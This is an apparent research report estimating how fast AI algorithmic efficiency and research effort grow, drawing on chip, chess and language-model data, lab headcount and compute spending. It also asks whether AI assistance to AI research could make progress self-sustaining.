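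Some of the most useful work may also come from people outside the team being counted. Developers of programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, devised the type of neural network that produced Stockfish's jump in 2020, but Stockfish's test counts do not include their work. Bloom and colleagues had a similar problem with the price of light. They wanted to include it, but could not construct a series covering all the relevant research because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the price's fall.

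They responded by studying only cases where they could match the research with its result. This makes each case more credible, but it may favour fields that depend little on outside ideas. If a team's borrowed ideas grow faster than its own effort, leaving those ideas out makes the estimate of r too high, and using that estimate for AI research would understate AI's contribution.

### Reading a constant growth rate

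If the number of chip researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, an 18-fold increase in research effort would have had to come from another source for chip density to keep doubling every two years.

The same reasoning applies to algorithmic efficiency, but the estimates of r from other software are too imprecise to give a useful figure for AI's share. For the company whose efficiency triples every year while its human and hardware effort doubles, the Stockfish value of r implies an AI multiplier that nearly doubles every year. If r were 2.42, the top of the vision interval, growth in researchers and experiment compute would explain more progress than occurred, and the formula would imply that AI's contribution shrinks by 21% a year.

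## Language models since 2012

Data on the efficiency of language models goes back to 2012. AI systems did little of the research for most of that time, so this data ought to give a better baseline than chips or chess. But researchers have to infer efficiency from old test results, whereas they can count the transistors on a chip. Dividing the estimated efficiency gain by growth in research effort makes sense only if the estimate reflects what researchers achieved.

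### The threefold estimate

The most widely used estimate, a gain of about 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who gathered test results for over 400 models, mostly from published papers. About 231 of the models had the necessary details: publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and amount of training text. Each had a score for predicting text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. The score is a loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next.

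They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

loss = floor + a/N^u + b/D^v

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other symbols are constants. Increasing N or D shrinks the term that contains it, with diminishing returns. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the equation also implies how fast loss falls as compute grows.

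A scaling law of this kind describes one training method at one time. Ho and colleagues modified it by replacing N and D with "effective" quantities that grow by a constant percentage every year. If effective data grows 50% a year and effective size doesn't change, a 2016 model trained on a billion words does as well as a 2015 model of the same size trained on 1.5 billion. Because compute depends on N times D, the growth rates of the two effective quantities add up to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

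"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x). The total is more reliable than the split between better use of parameters and better use of data, because fits that attribute more of the gain to one attribute less to the other. Neither rate differs significantly from zero on its own.

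Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress changed by letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. The difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. With other cutoffs, the later rate was usually only slightly faster, which they did not consider strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. Their test has little statistical power, so it could have missed a moderate change.

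The equation also assumes a constant growth rate, which is partly why the fitted series is steady. This weakens the case for treating these years as a steady growth path and finding r by simple division.

### Efficiency as a residual

Efficiency in this sense is a residual, the part of the improvement that growth in training compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with total factor productivity, which economists calculate similarly, by subtracting the contribution of labour and capital from growth in output.

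Like total factor productivity, the measured gain in efficiency includes some odd things. One is better training text, which Ho and colleagues cannot distinguish from better use of the same text. Another is longer contexts, which let models draw on more of the preceding text when they predict a word. Ho and colleagues roughly calculate that longer contexts reduced loss each year by 10–60% as much as algorithmic progress did.

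The residual, which is the estimated contribution of better methods, is also smaller than the contribution of compute subtracted to find it. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies that better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while training compute grew about a million-fold. No comparison in the dataset shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold, probably because nobody trained large enough models in the early years. Because better methods and larger training runs arrived together, any error in estimating how much compute helps also causes an error in the residual.

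### Later estimates

The size of that error is easiest to see in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which replaces loss with the capability score behind the ECI. Its equation is simpler:

capability = k × log(training compute) + q

Here q stands for the quality of methods and data, and k for how much extra compute helps. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Models in the same generation share a training recipe, so most of the difference between them should come from compute.

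The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of model family. It is 4x a year with LLaMA 2 alone and 20x with LLaMA 3.1. The LLaMA 3.1 figure is higher because compute seemed to help those models less, which left more of the improvement unexplained. The full range is 1x to 50x.

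Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated a rate closer to the original one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Epoch AI lists their estimate as 3x a year, while Cunningham and colleagues list it as 3.5x, and the two also differ on what it covers. The 2024 estimate covered only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Companies then post-train the model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Later estimates include some of the gains from post-training, but it is hard to say how much because companies disclose so little about post-training compute.

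Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho, a joint first author of the 2024 paper, gave a personal best guess of 10x a year for all training. Ho judged this from the other estimates and from individual comparisons between models. In one, a recent small OpenAI model did far better on a knowledge test than GPT-3 with the same training compute, which suggests 2–5x a year. Other comparisons give nonsensical rates. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute, which works out to a 244-million-fold gain per year.

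| Estimate | What it counts | Gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x; 1.5x to 64x when recalculated on newer data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training, without distilled models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3x to 3.5x | 2x to 40x |
| Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80% interval, by judgement) |

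The 2024 estimate of about 3x and the 2026 estimate of 10x cover different parts of training, so the increase is not evidence of acceleration. The 2024 figure may also be far too high. Epoch AI reports an objection from Parker Whitfill that the 2024 equation treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation cannot properly separate the effects of compute and methods, and the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

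If efficiency had improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Anson Ho doubts that design changes can explain this, since the two models are fairly similar, and thinks much of the gain came from better data. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on data. This report's definition of research effort excludes data bought from outside suppliers, so an analyst using it would credit the effects of that data to researchers or AI instead.

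### Taking the improvements apart

Larger training runs may explain much of the rest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They first ran ablations, changing one component of a small Transformer at a time and measuring the compute needed to reach the same loss. The components included the method of encoding word order and the optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training.

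Most of the improvements were worth less than 2x. Together with the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, they gave a combined gain of 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x, which suggests that multiplying published gains together overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues then included other studies' estimates for three things they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word. This brought the total to about 76x, a factor of 290 short of 22,000x.

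All of this was at small scale, so they next trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run. A Transformer without the later refinements improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those refinements seem to give about the same benefit at any size.

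They found one other scale-dependent improvement, by calculation rather than experiment. Influential advice from 2020 was to use most of any increase in compute to train a larger model. In 2022 researchers showed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, a rule called Chinchilla scaling. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small training runs but more in large ones.

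At the scale of 2023 training runs, the switch to the Transformer gives an extrapolated efficiency gain of 352x, Chinchilla scaling gives 3.7x and everything else gives 2.6x. The combined gain is about 3,360x, and the two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, account for 88% of it on a log scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency grew 2.1x a year for models whose compute kept pace with the trend. For tiny training runs of 10^16 arithmetic operations, methods improved only about 20-fold in ten years, or 1.35x a year, compared with the 32-fold gain Moore's law would have given over the same time.

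The 88% is much less certain than the growing gap between the two designs. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, whereas the 2023 figure is calculated for 1.3 × 10^22, over 100,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in how the designs scale is 25% larger or smaller than they measured. They acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well.

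The time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level has fallen, which is also evidence of real progress at a fixed scale. Because the target is fixed, larger frontier runs cannot explain the fall, though faster chips may explain some of it. Anson Ho adds that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependence.

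### When compute passes for research

When the value of a method depends on scale, measured progress also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that makes no discoveries and trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer each year with more compute. The model's efficiency appears to grow 63% a year compared with an LSTM given the same compute, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

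Cunningham and colleagues reduce the problem to two models of capability, C. The conventional one is

C = A·T

where T is training compute. Better methods help equally at every scale, and an analyst who knows C and T can find A by division. Their alternative is deliberately extreme:

C = min(A, T)·T

where min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Methods now help only as far as there is enough compute to exploit them.

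Suppose researchers discover a method with an A of 1,000 and then find nothing more, while their company quadruples its training compute every year, starting from 10. If the second model is true and an analyst believes the first, the figures look like this:

| Year | Training compute (T) | True A | Capability (C) | Efficiency as measured (C/T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
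| 1 | 40 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 40 |
| 2 | 160 | 1,000 | 25,600 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 1,000 | 409,600 | 640 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 1,000 | 2,560,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10,240 | 1,000 | 10,240,000 | 1,000 |

Measured efficiency quadruples annually for three years, although research has produced nothing since the start. Progress stops once compute has caught up with the method. If the company was also hiring during those years, the analyst would wrongly credit the gains to the new staff. The analyst could also undervalue research. If researchers doubled A to 2,000 in year 0, capability would stay at 100, and their work would seem worthless until the company bought more chips.

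Cunningham and colleagues write that the experiments show "conclusively" that the conventional model is wrong. That seems fair for the switch from LSTM to Transformer. But the falling cost of matching GPT-2 suggests that the second model isn't close to the truth.

They also reply on the researchers' behalf that the methods of this period may have worked best at large scale because compute was growing and everyone knew it. A laboratory that expects ten times the compute next year has little reason to make small runs more efficient, and one that expects no more compute could neither test nor use a method that only helps in huge runs. If training compute were fixed, researchers, human or artificial, might work on getting more from small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

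The reply is plausible, and it matters for forecasts because it means software progress could continue even if compute growth stopped. It is a weaker defense of the historical figures. Even if researchers chose large-scale methods deliberately, the size of the gain still depended on the compute that companies later bought.

In a model by Whitfill and colleagues, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. They apply it to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that one must grow in proportion to the other. Under OpenAI's projections for compute, AI systems would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The model's assumptions rule out runaway progress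 driven by software alone, so the result is not independent evidence against it.

### The effect on r

Cunningham and colleagues calculate r for AI research by dividing the log growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Both grow about threefold a year, so r is about 1. The efficiency figure covers 2012 to 2023, while the growth in researchers and chips is from the last few years. If effort grew at the same rate, a 10x yearly gain in efficiency would give an r of 2.1. The 2.1x gain that Gundlach and colleagues found at the frontier would give 0.68, and their small-scale rate would give about 0.27.

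Forecasts of what happens when AI systems take over the research depend on this number, r. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years if r stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, but they stress that the uncertainty is substantial. Anson Ho argues that existing models overstate r because none of them explicitly treats growth in training compute as a source of software progress.

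As a rough correction, suppose efficiency appears to grow 3x a year, but 1.63x of that comes from training compute that grows 4.1x a year, as in the comparison with LSTMs. Research then accounts for the remaining 1.84x. If research effort triples every year, the correction lowers r from 1 to 0.56.

An analyst who keeps using an r of 1 can still estimate AI's contribution correctly if training compute and measured efficiency keep growing at their old rates. The analyst overstates both the returns to research and the amount of progress due to research, and these errors cancel exactly. They stop cancelling when the growth of training compute changes. If it speeds up to 8x a year while research continues as before, measured efficiency growth settles at about 3.8x a year, and the analyst finds an AI multiplier growing 1.26x a year even though AI has contributed nothing.

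If training compute stops growing and measured efficiency still triples every year, the same analyst finds no growth in AI's contribution. With an r of 0.56, however, the AI multiplier would have to grow 2.4x a year. Something like this may have happened recently, since GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but better data could also explain the progress.

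## Researchers and experiment compute at the leading AI companies

To find r or the AI multiplier, an analyst also needs to know how fast research effort is growing, and no leading AI company publishes enough to calculate this. Outsiders have to estimate it from press reports, financial filings and chip sales.

### Headcount

In 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to The Information. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of staff growth over longer periods, both of 2–3x a year. One, from Epoch AI, covers total staff at frontier laboratories from 2023 to 2025. The other, from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), covers OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and uses headcounts from PitchBook, a provider of data on private companies.

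OpenAI's hiring seems to be near the bottom of that range in 2026. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company plans to reach 8,000 employees by the end of the year. The article also links the hiring to a push to sell AI products to businesses, so many of the new staff may not be researchers.

All the headcount figures count all staff, not just researchers. If researchers are a constant fraction of staff, this doesn't affect the growth rate. But if total staff grew 2.5x in a year while researchers fell from 60% to 40% of the total, the number of researchers grew only 1.7x. Reorganisations can also distort the figures. Epoch AI's *AI companies* counts staff in Google's main AI division, which gained people Google already employed when two research groups merged to form Google DeepMind.

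### What OpenAI spends on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to final training runs. Its figure for the total, $5 billion, is based on documents that OpenAI shared with investors and that journalists saw. These listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

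Epoch AI then estimated the cost of training the models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and the end of March 2025. This period is slightly later than the spending year because models come out some time after they are trained. GPT-4.5, by far the most expensive, probably took between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip the industry usually uses as its unit of computing power) running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of those ranges give about $390 million, most of the $500 million total for all the models. Even the highest values for GPT-4.5 give $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D compute budget.

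Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these totals with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

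Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Denain and Wu's figures measure spending, which is the right measure for a cost share, rather than calculations performed. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of calculations than of spending.

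### How fast experiment compute is growing

A breakdown for a single year doesn't give a growth rate, so Cunningham and colleagues use the growth of worldwide AI computing capacity, about 3.3x a year. The 90% interval is 2.7x to 4.1x, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that this rate comes from a trend fitted to the computing power sold each quarter. Chipmakers seldom publish exact sales, so Epoch AI works them out from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

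The trend starts in 2022, so it includes the rush for chips after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI now finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6x in 2023.

Worldwide chip sales are a crude proxy for the compute that a few AI companies use for experiments. The largest companies have been increasing their share of the world's chips, so sales may understate how fast their total compute has grown. But they have also been using a larger share of that compute to serve customers, so sales may overstate the growth in compute for experiments.

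A rough estimate of the growth in OpenAI's R&D compute from 2024 to 2025 is 2.7x. The company disclosed that its data centre capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more with each watt, computing power grew faster than capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both years. R&D took about 74% of the company's compute spending in 2024 but only about half of its compute in 2025. Multiplying the fourfold growth in total compute by 0.5/0.74 gives the estimate of 2.7x.

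An estimate based on spending is slightly lower. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, a rise of 1.8x. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, 1.8x the spending would buy 2.3x the compute. Both results are well below 3.3x, though they cover one company for one year.

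Figures for total compute spending are available for 2026, but how much the companies spent on experiments is unknown. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Anthropic had spent around $3 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI's article on frontier laboratories. Part of the increase came from higher prices, as the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% by May. A large part presumably went on serving customers, since Anthropic's revenue was growing even faster than its compute spending.

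### Calculating research effort

Combining researchers and compute requires their cost shares. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, which found that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If researchers have a weight of one third and grow 2.5x a year, and experiment compute has a weight of two thirds and grows 3.3x, then

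g_R = 1/3 × 0.92 + 2/3 × 1.19 = 1.10

or about 3.0x a year. The weights hardly matter here because the two inputs grow at similar rates. They matter a great deal if a company stops hiring:

| Yearly growth of inputs | Researchers 1/3, compute 2/3 | Researchers 2/3, compute 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers 2.5x, compute 3.3x | 3.0x | 2.7x |
| Researchers 2.5x, compute 2.5x | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| No new researchers, compute 3.3x | 2.2x | 1.5x |

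If r is 1 and efficiency keeps tripling every year after hiring stops, AI assistance must be raising research effort by a further amount each year to make up the difference. That amount is 1.35x with compute weighted at two thirds and 2.0x with compute weighted at one third.

The one-third share is uncertain, partly because AI companies pay so much in stock. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is 40% of total pay. If total pay is a third of research costs, counting only salaries would give a share of one sixth. The estimated growth in effort would then be 3.2x a year instead of 3.0x, or 2.7x instead of 2.2x if hiring stopped.

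If OpenAI's staff doubles and its compute grows three- to fourfold in 2026, its research effort would grow by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2. This assumes that researchers' share of staff and experiments' share of compute both stay constant, and neither seems likely to.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

If analysts knew the cost shares for every year, they could update the weights as spending changed. They have only one estimate, so they have to guess how the shares change as compute grows faster than staff. That change depends on how easily one input can replace the other.

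Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay and a company that minimises its costs responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Assuming that σ is constant gives a formula for research effort:

R = (w·E^ρ + (1 − w)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

E is experiment compute and L is the number of researchers, each relative to its starting level, and w is compute's initial cost share. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits overall progress. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the weighted average used above, with constant cost shares. When σ is 0, research needs compute and researchers in fixed proportions.

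With w at two thirds, a tenfold increase in one input has these effects on research effort:

| σ | Ten times the compute, same researchers | Ten times the researchers, same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 6.2x | 3.2x |
| 1 | 4.6x | 2.2x |
| 0.5 | 2.5x | 1.4x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x |

The right-hand column is relevant if AI systems can do a researcher's job and a company can run huge numbers of them. If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of researchers would raise effort by no more than 1.5x unless experiment compute grew too. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, software progress on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as research advances, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

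### Two estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. If companies minimise their costs, then

log(E/L) = σ × log(pay / price of compute) + constant

The dataset contains 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Pay data came from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where possible, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute was the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. The analysis assumes that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025.

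The result was a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. This would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

Their alternative version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. As those models grow, the same experiment compute allows fewer useful experiments, so the formula replaces E with E/T, where T is training compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18, or 0.42 allowing for data errors). The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ near zero would make researchers and near-frontier experiments almost perfect complements.

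The two versions disagree because they imply opposite price trends. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Spending a larger share on something as it gets cheaper means using it to replace something else. But the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than pay, because training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. Spending a larger share on something as it gets more expensive suggests that there is no good replacement for it.

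The data for both versions are weak, and the data on experiment compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

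The second estimate also fits poorly with the companies' hiring. If research needs people and frontier experiments in fixed proportions, and the number of frontier experiments stayed constant, the companies had little reason to double or triple their staff every year. They may have been getting better at learning from small experiments, but the model treats that ability as constant too.

Whitfill and Wu report qualitatively similar results in every check. That seems to overstate the robustness of their first version, because a different way of calculating compute prices lowered its σ from 2.58 to 0.89. The lower estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 1 but far from strong substitution. In the frontier-experiment version, σ stayed close to zero in most checks.

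They don't firmly endorse either version. The first has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and might learn to do so more reliably.

The choice of version has a large effect on measured effort when compute outgrows staff. Take a company that starts with the two inputs in balance, then doubles its researchers and quadruples its experiment compute every year for three years. Its research effort grows by these factors:

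| Version | Training compute also grows 4x a year | Training compute doesn't grow |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute, σ = 2.58 | 41x | 41x |
| Constant cost shares, σ = 1 | 32x | 32x |
| Frontier experiments, σ = 0 | 1x | 8x |

If efficiency had tripled every year over the same period, dividing the log growth rates would give an r of about 0.9 in the first row and 0.95 in the second. In the third row, r would be about 1.6 if training compute stayed constant, but if training compute quadrupled, effort would not grow and r could not be calculated. An analyst therefore has to use the same version to estimate r and to measure AI's contribution.

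The last row shows another way to mistake a change in compute for AI assistance. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If final training runs stop growing, each experiment can be closer to frontier size for the same money. Under the frontier-experiment version, research effort would then speed up without any help from AI, and the usual index would not capture this.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest better ways to measure σ. A laboratory could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling may be too small a change to reveal σ. With w at two thirds, doubling the researchers raises effort 1.3x if σ is 2.58 and 1.2x if it is 0.5, and few managers could tell the two apart. A tenfold increase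 gives a much larger difference, 3.2x against 1.4x, but managers have less experience with changes of that size.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues use these input figures to ask whether AI already improves research enough for progress to accelerate without growth in staff or compute. They assume r is 1 and estimate that the ECI rises 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

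If better algorithms raise the index as much as extra compute does, gaining one ECI point requires the logarithm of efficiency to rise by 1/6.5, or about 0.15. With an r of 1, the logarithm of research effort must rise by the same amount. So if each new point makes AI useful enough to raise research effort by about 15%, that is just enough to produce the next point, and progress accelerates if the increase is larger.

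To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no uplift at the start of that period, and they took a fourfold uplift at the end from a survey of Anthropic staff. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required an uplift of nearly 12x over the same 16 points.

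Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's productivity, whereas the threshold is for total research effort, which includes experiments. If AI made researchers four times as productive but had no effect on experiment compute, and researchers have a weight of one third, effort would rise only 1.6x, or about 3% per point. The comparison is also inexact because the survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

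Uncertainty about r matters at least as much. If r were 0.56, as in the rough correction for growing training runs, the threshold would rise to 27% per point. If efficiency grows 10x a year and r is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The calibration also assumes that better algorithms and extra compute are interchangeable, which the experiments on scale-dependent progress contradict.

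The 9% is an average since February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues expect the current return to be higher because each step in capability seems to help research more than the one before. Chan and colleagues likewise think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The calibration does not account for METR's findings on Anthropic, which came out two months later, in November 2026.

It also leaves out growth in research inference compute. In its launch post for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that coding inference's share of research compute rose 100-fold over six months. The amount of compute used for coding inference must have grown even more, because total research compute was rising too. If the total doubled in those six months, coding inference compute grew 200-fold.

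A share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less, and probably far less. Cunningham and colleagues set this growth aside because inference is probably still a small part of research spending. Some of the growth will also have reduced the compute available for experiments, since a chip running a coding agent can't run an experiment at the same time.

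## The faster capability trend of 2024 and Claude Mythos Preview

Capability scores across the industry began rising faster in 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic's scores jumped above the company's own trend. The people who measured these rises did not attribute most of either one to AI doing research.

### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The data covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to those records and tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where they meet. 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The record rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

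A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard criteria that penalise extra complexity. The bent line scored better on both, with odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in its favour. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line scored better in 90% of the samples on one criterion and about 80% on the other. The size and date of the speed-up are less certain, with 90% intervals of 1.3x to 3.1x and March 2023 to August 2024.

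*General capability* likens the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine how much a point is worth. A doubling in points gained per year is therefore not necessarily a doubling in anything else. METR's time horizon, which is measured in minutes of human work, also shows a speed-up, but it is smaller (40%) and later (October 2024).

The acceleration followed an unusually flat year. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and thirteen months later GPT-4 Turbo had raised the record only to 127.3. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.3. Some of the fast growth may have been the industry catching up after a slow period.

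In a later analysis, Epoch AI compared eight types of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted the following months. The most accurate used one straight line for reasoning models and another for all other models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, a skill they learn largely through reinforcement learning. They began with a jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

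OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, after the interval for the bend had ended. The original method may explain this mismatch. It fits two lines that have to meet, so it cannot represent a sudden jump, and a jump in September would pull the fitted bend earlier. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, had already scored 132.3 in May. Reasoning models may therefore not be the whole explanation, although that score has a wide margin of error.

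The pattern of progress suggests that reinforcement learning was important. Epoch AI found the speed-up in measures dominated by mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and reward the model for getting it right. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, where models get five attempts to write working code and have no outside tools, but the analysis could have missed one because it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data.

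### Why AI is an unlikely cause of the bend

In April 2024, AI systems could do very little research. METR measured GPT-4 Turbo's 50% time horizon at under seven minutes. A model like that could suggest a few lines of code but not carry out an experiment. Coding agents, which do longer programming jobs on their own, came into wide use only in 2025. The models released in mid-2024 also depended on research from the previous year, when the tools were even worse.

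AI's help still seems to have been modest a year after the capability trend sped up in 2024. Respondents to METR's survey on AI tool use estimated retrospectively that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR has tentative reasons to think these estimates are too high, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group.

An uplift of 1.3x is much too small for AI alone to have made software progress 1.85x faster. With a λ of 0.5, AI would have had to increase total research effort, which includes both experiments and researchers, 3.4x. Even with a λ of 1, the increase would have had to be 1.85x.

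Investment is a more plausible cause. In 2023 OpenAI's staff doubled and Anthropic's grew 3.5x, while the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew roughly sixfold. Faster growth in research inputs takes time to affect efficiency, so this expansion could well have sped up progress in 2024. Reinforcement learning also gave companies a new way to turn compute into capability, and such a discovery can speed up progress even if inputs keep growing at the same rate.

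Outsiders can't divide the credit between these causes because they don't know how much compute went into o1-preview, o1 and o3, the models that seem to have caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's dataset includes training compute estimates for some models, but the entries for these three are blank.

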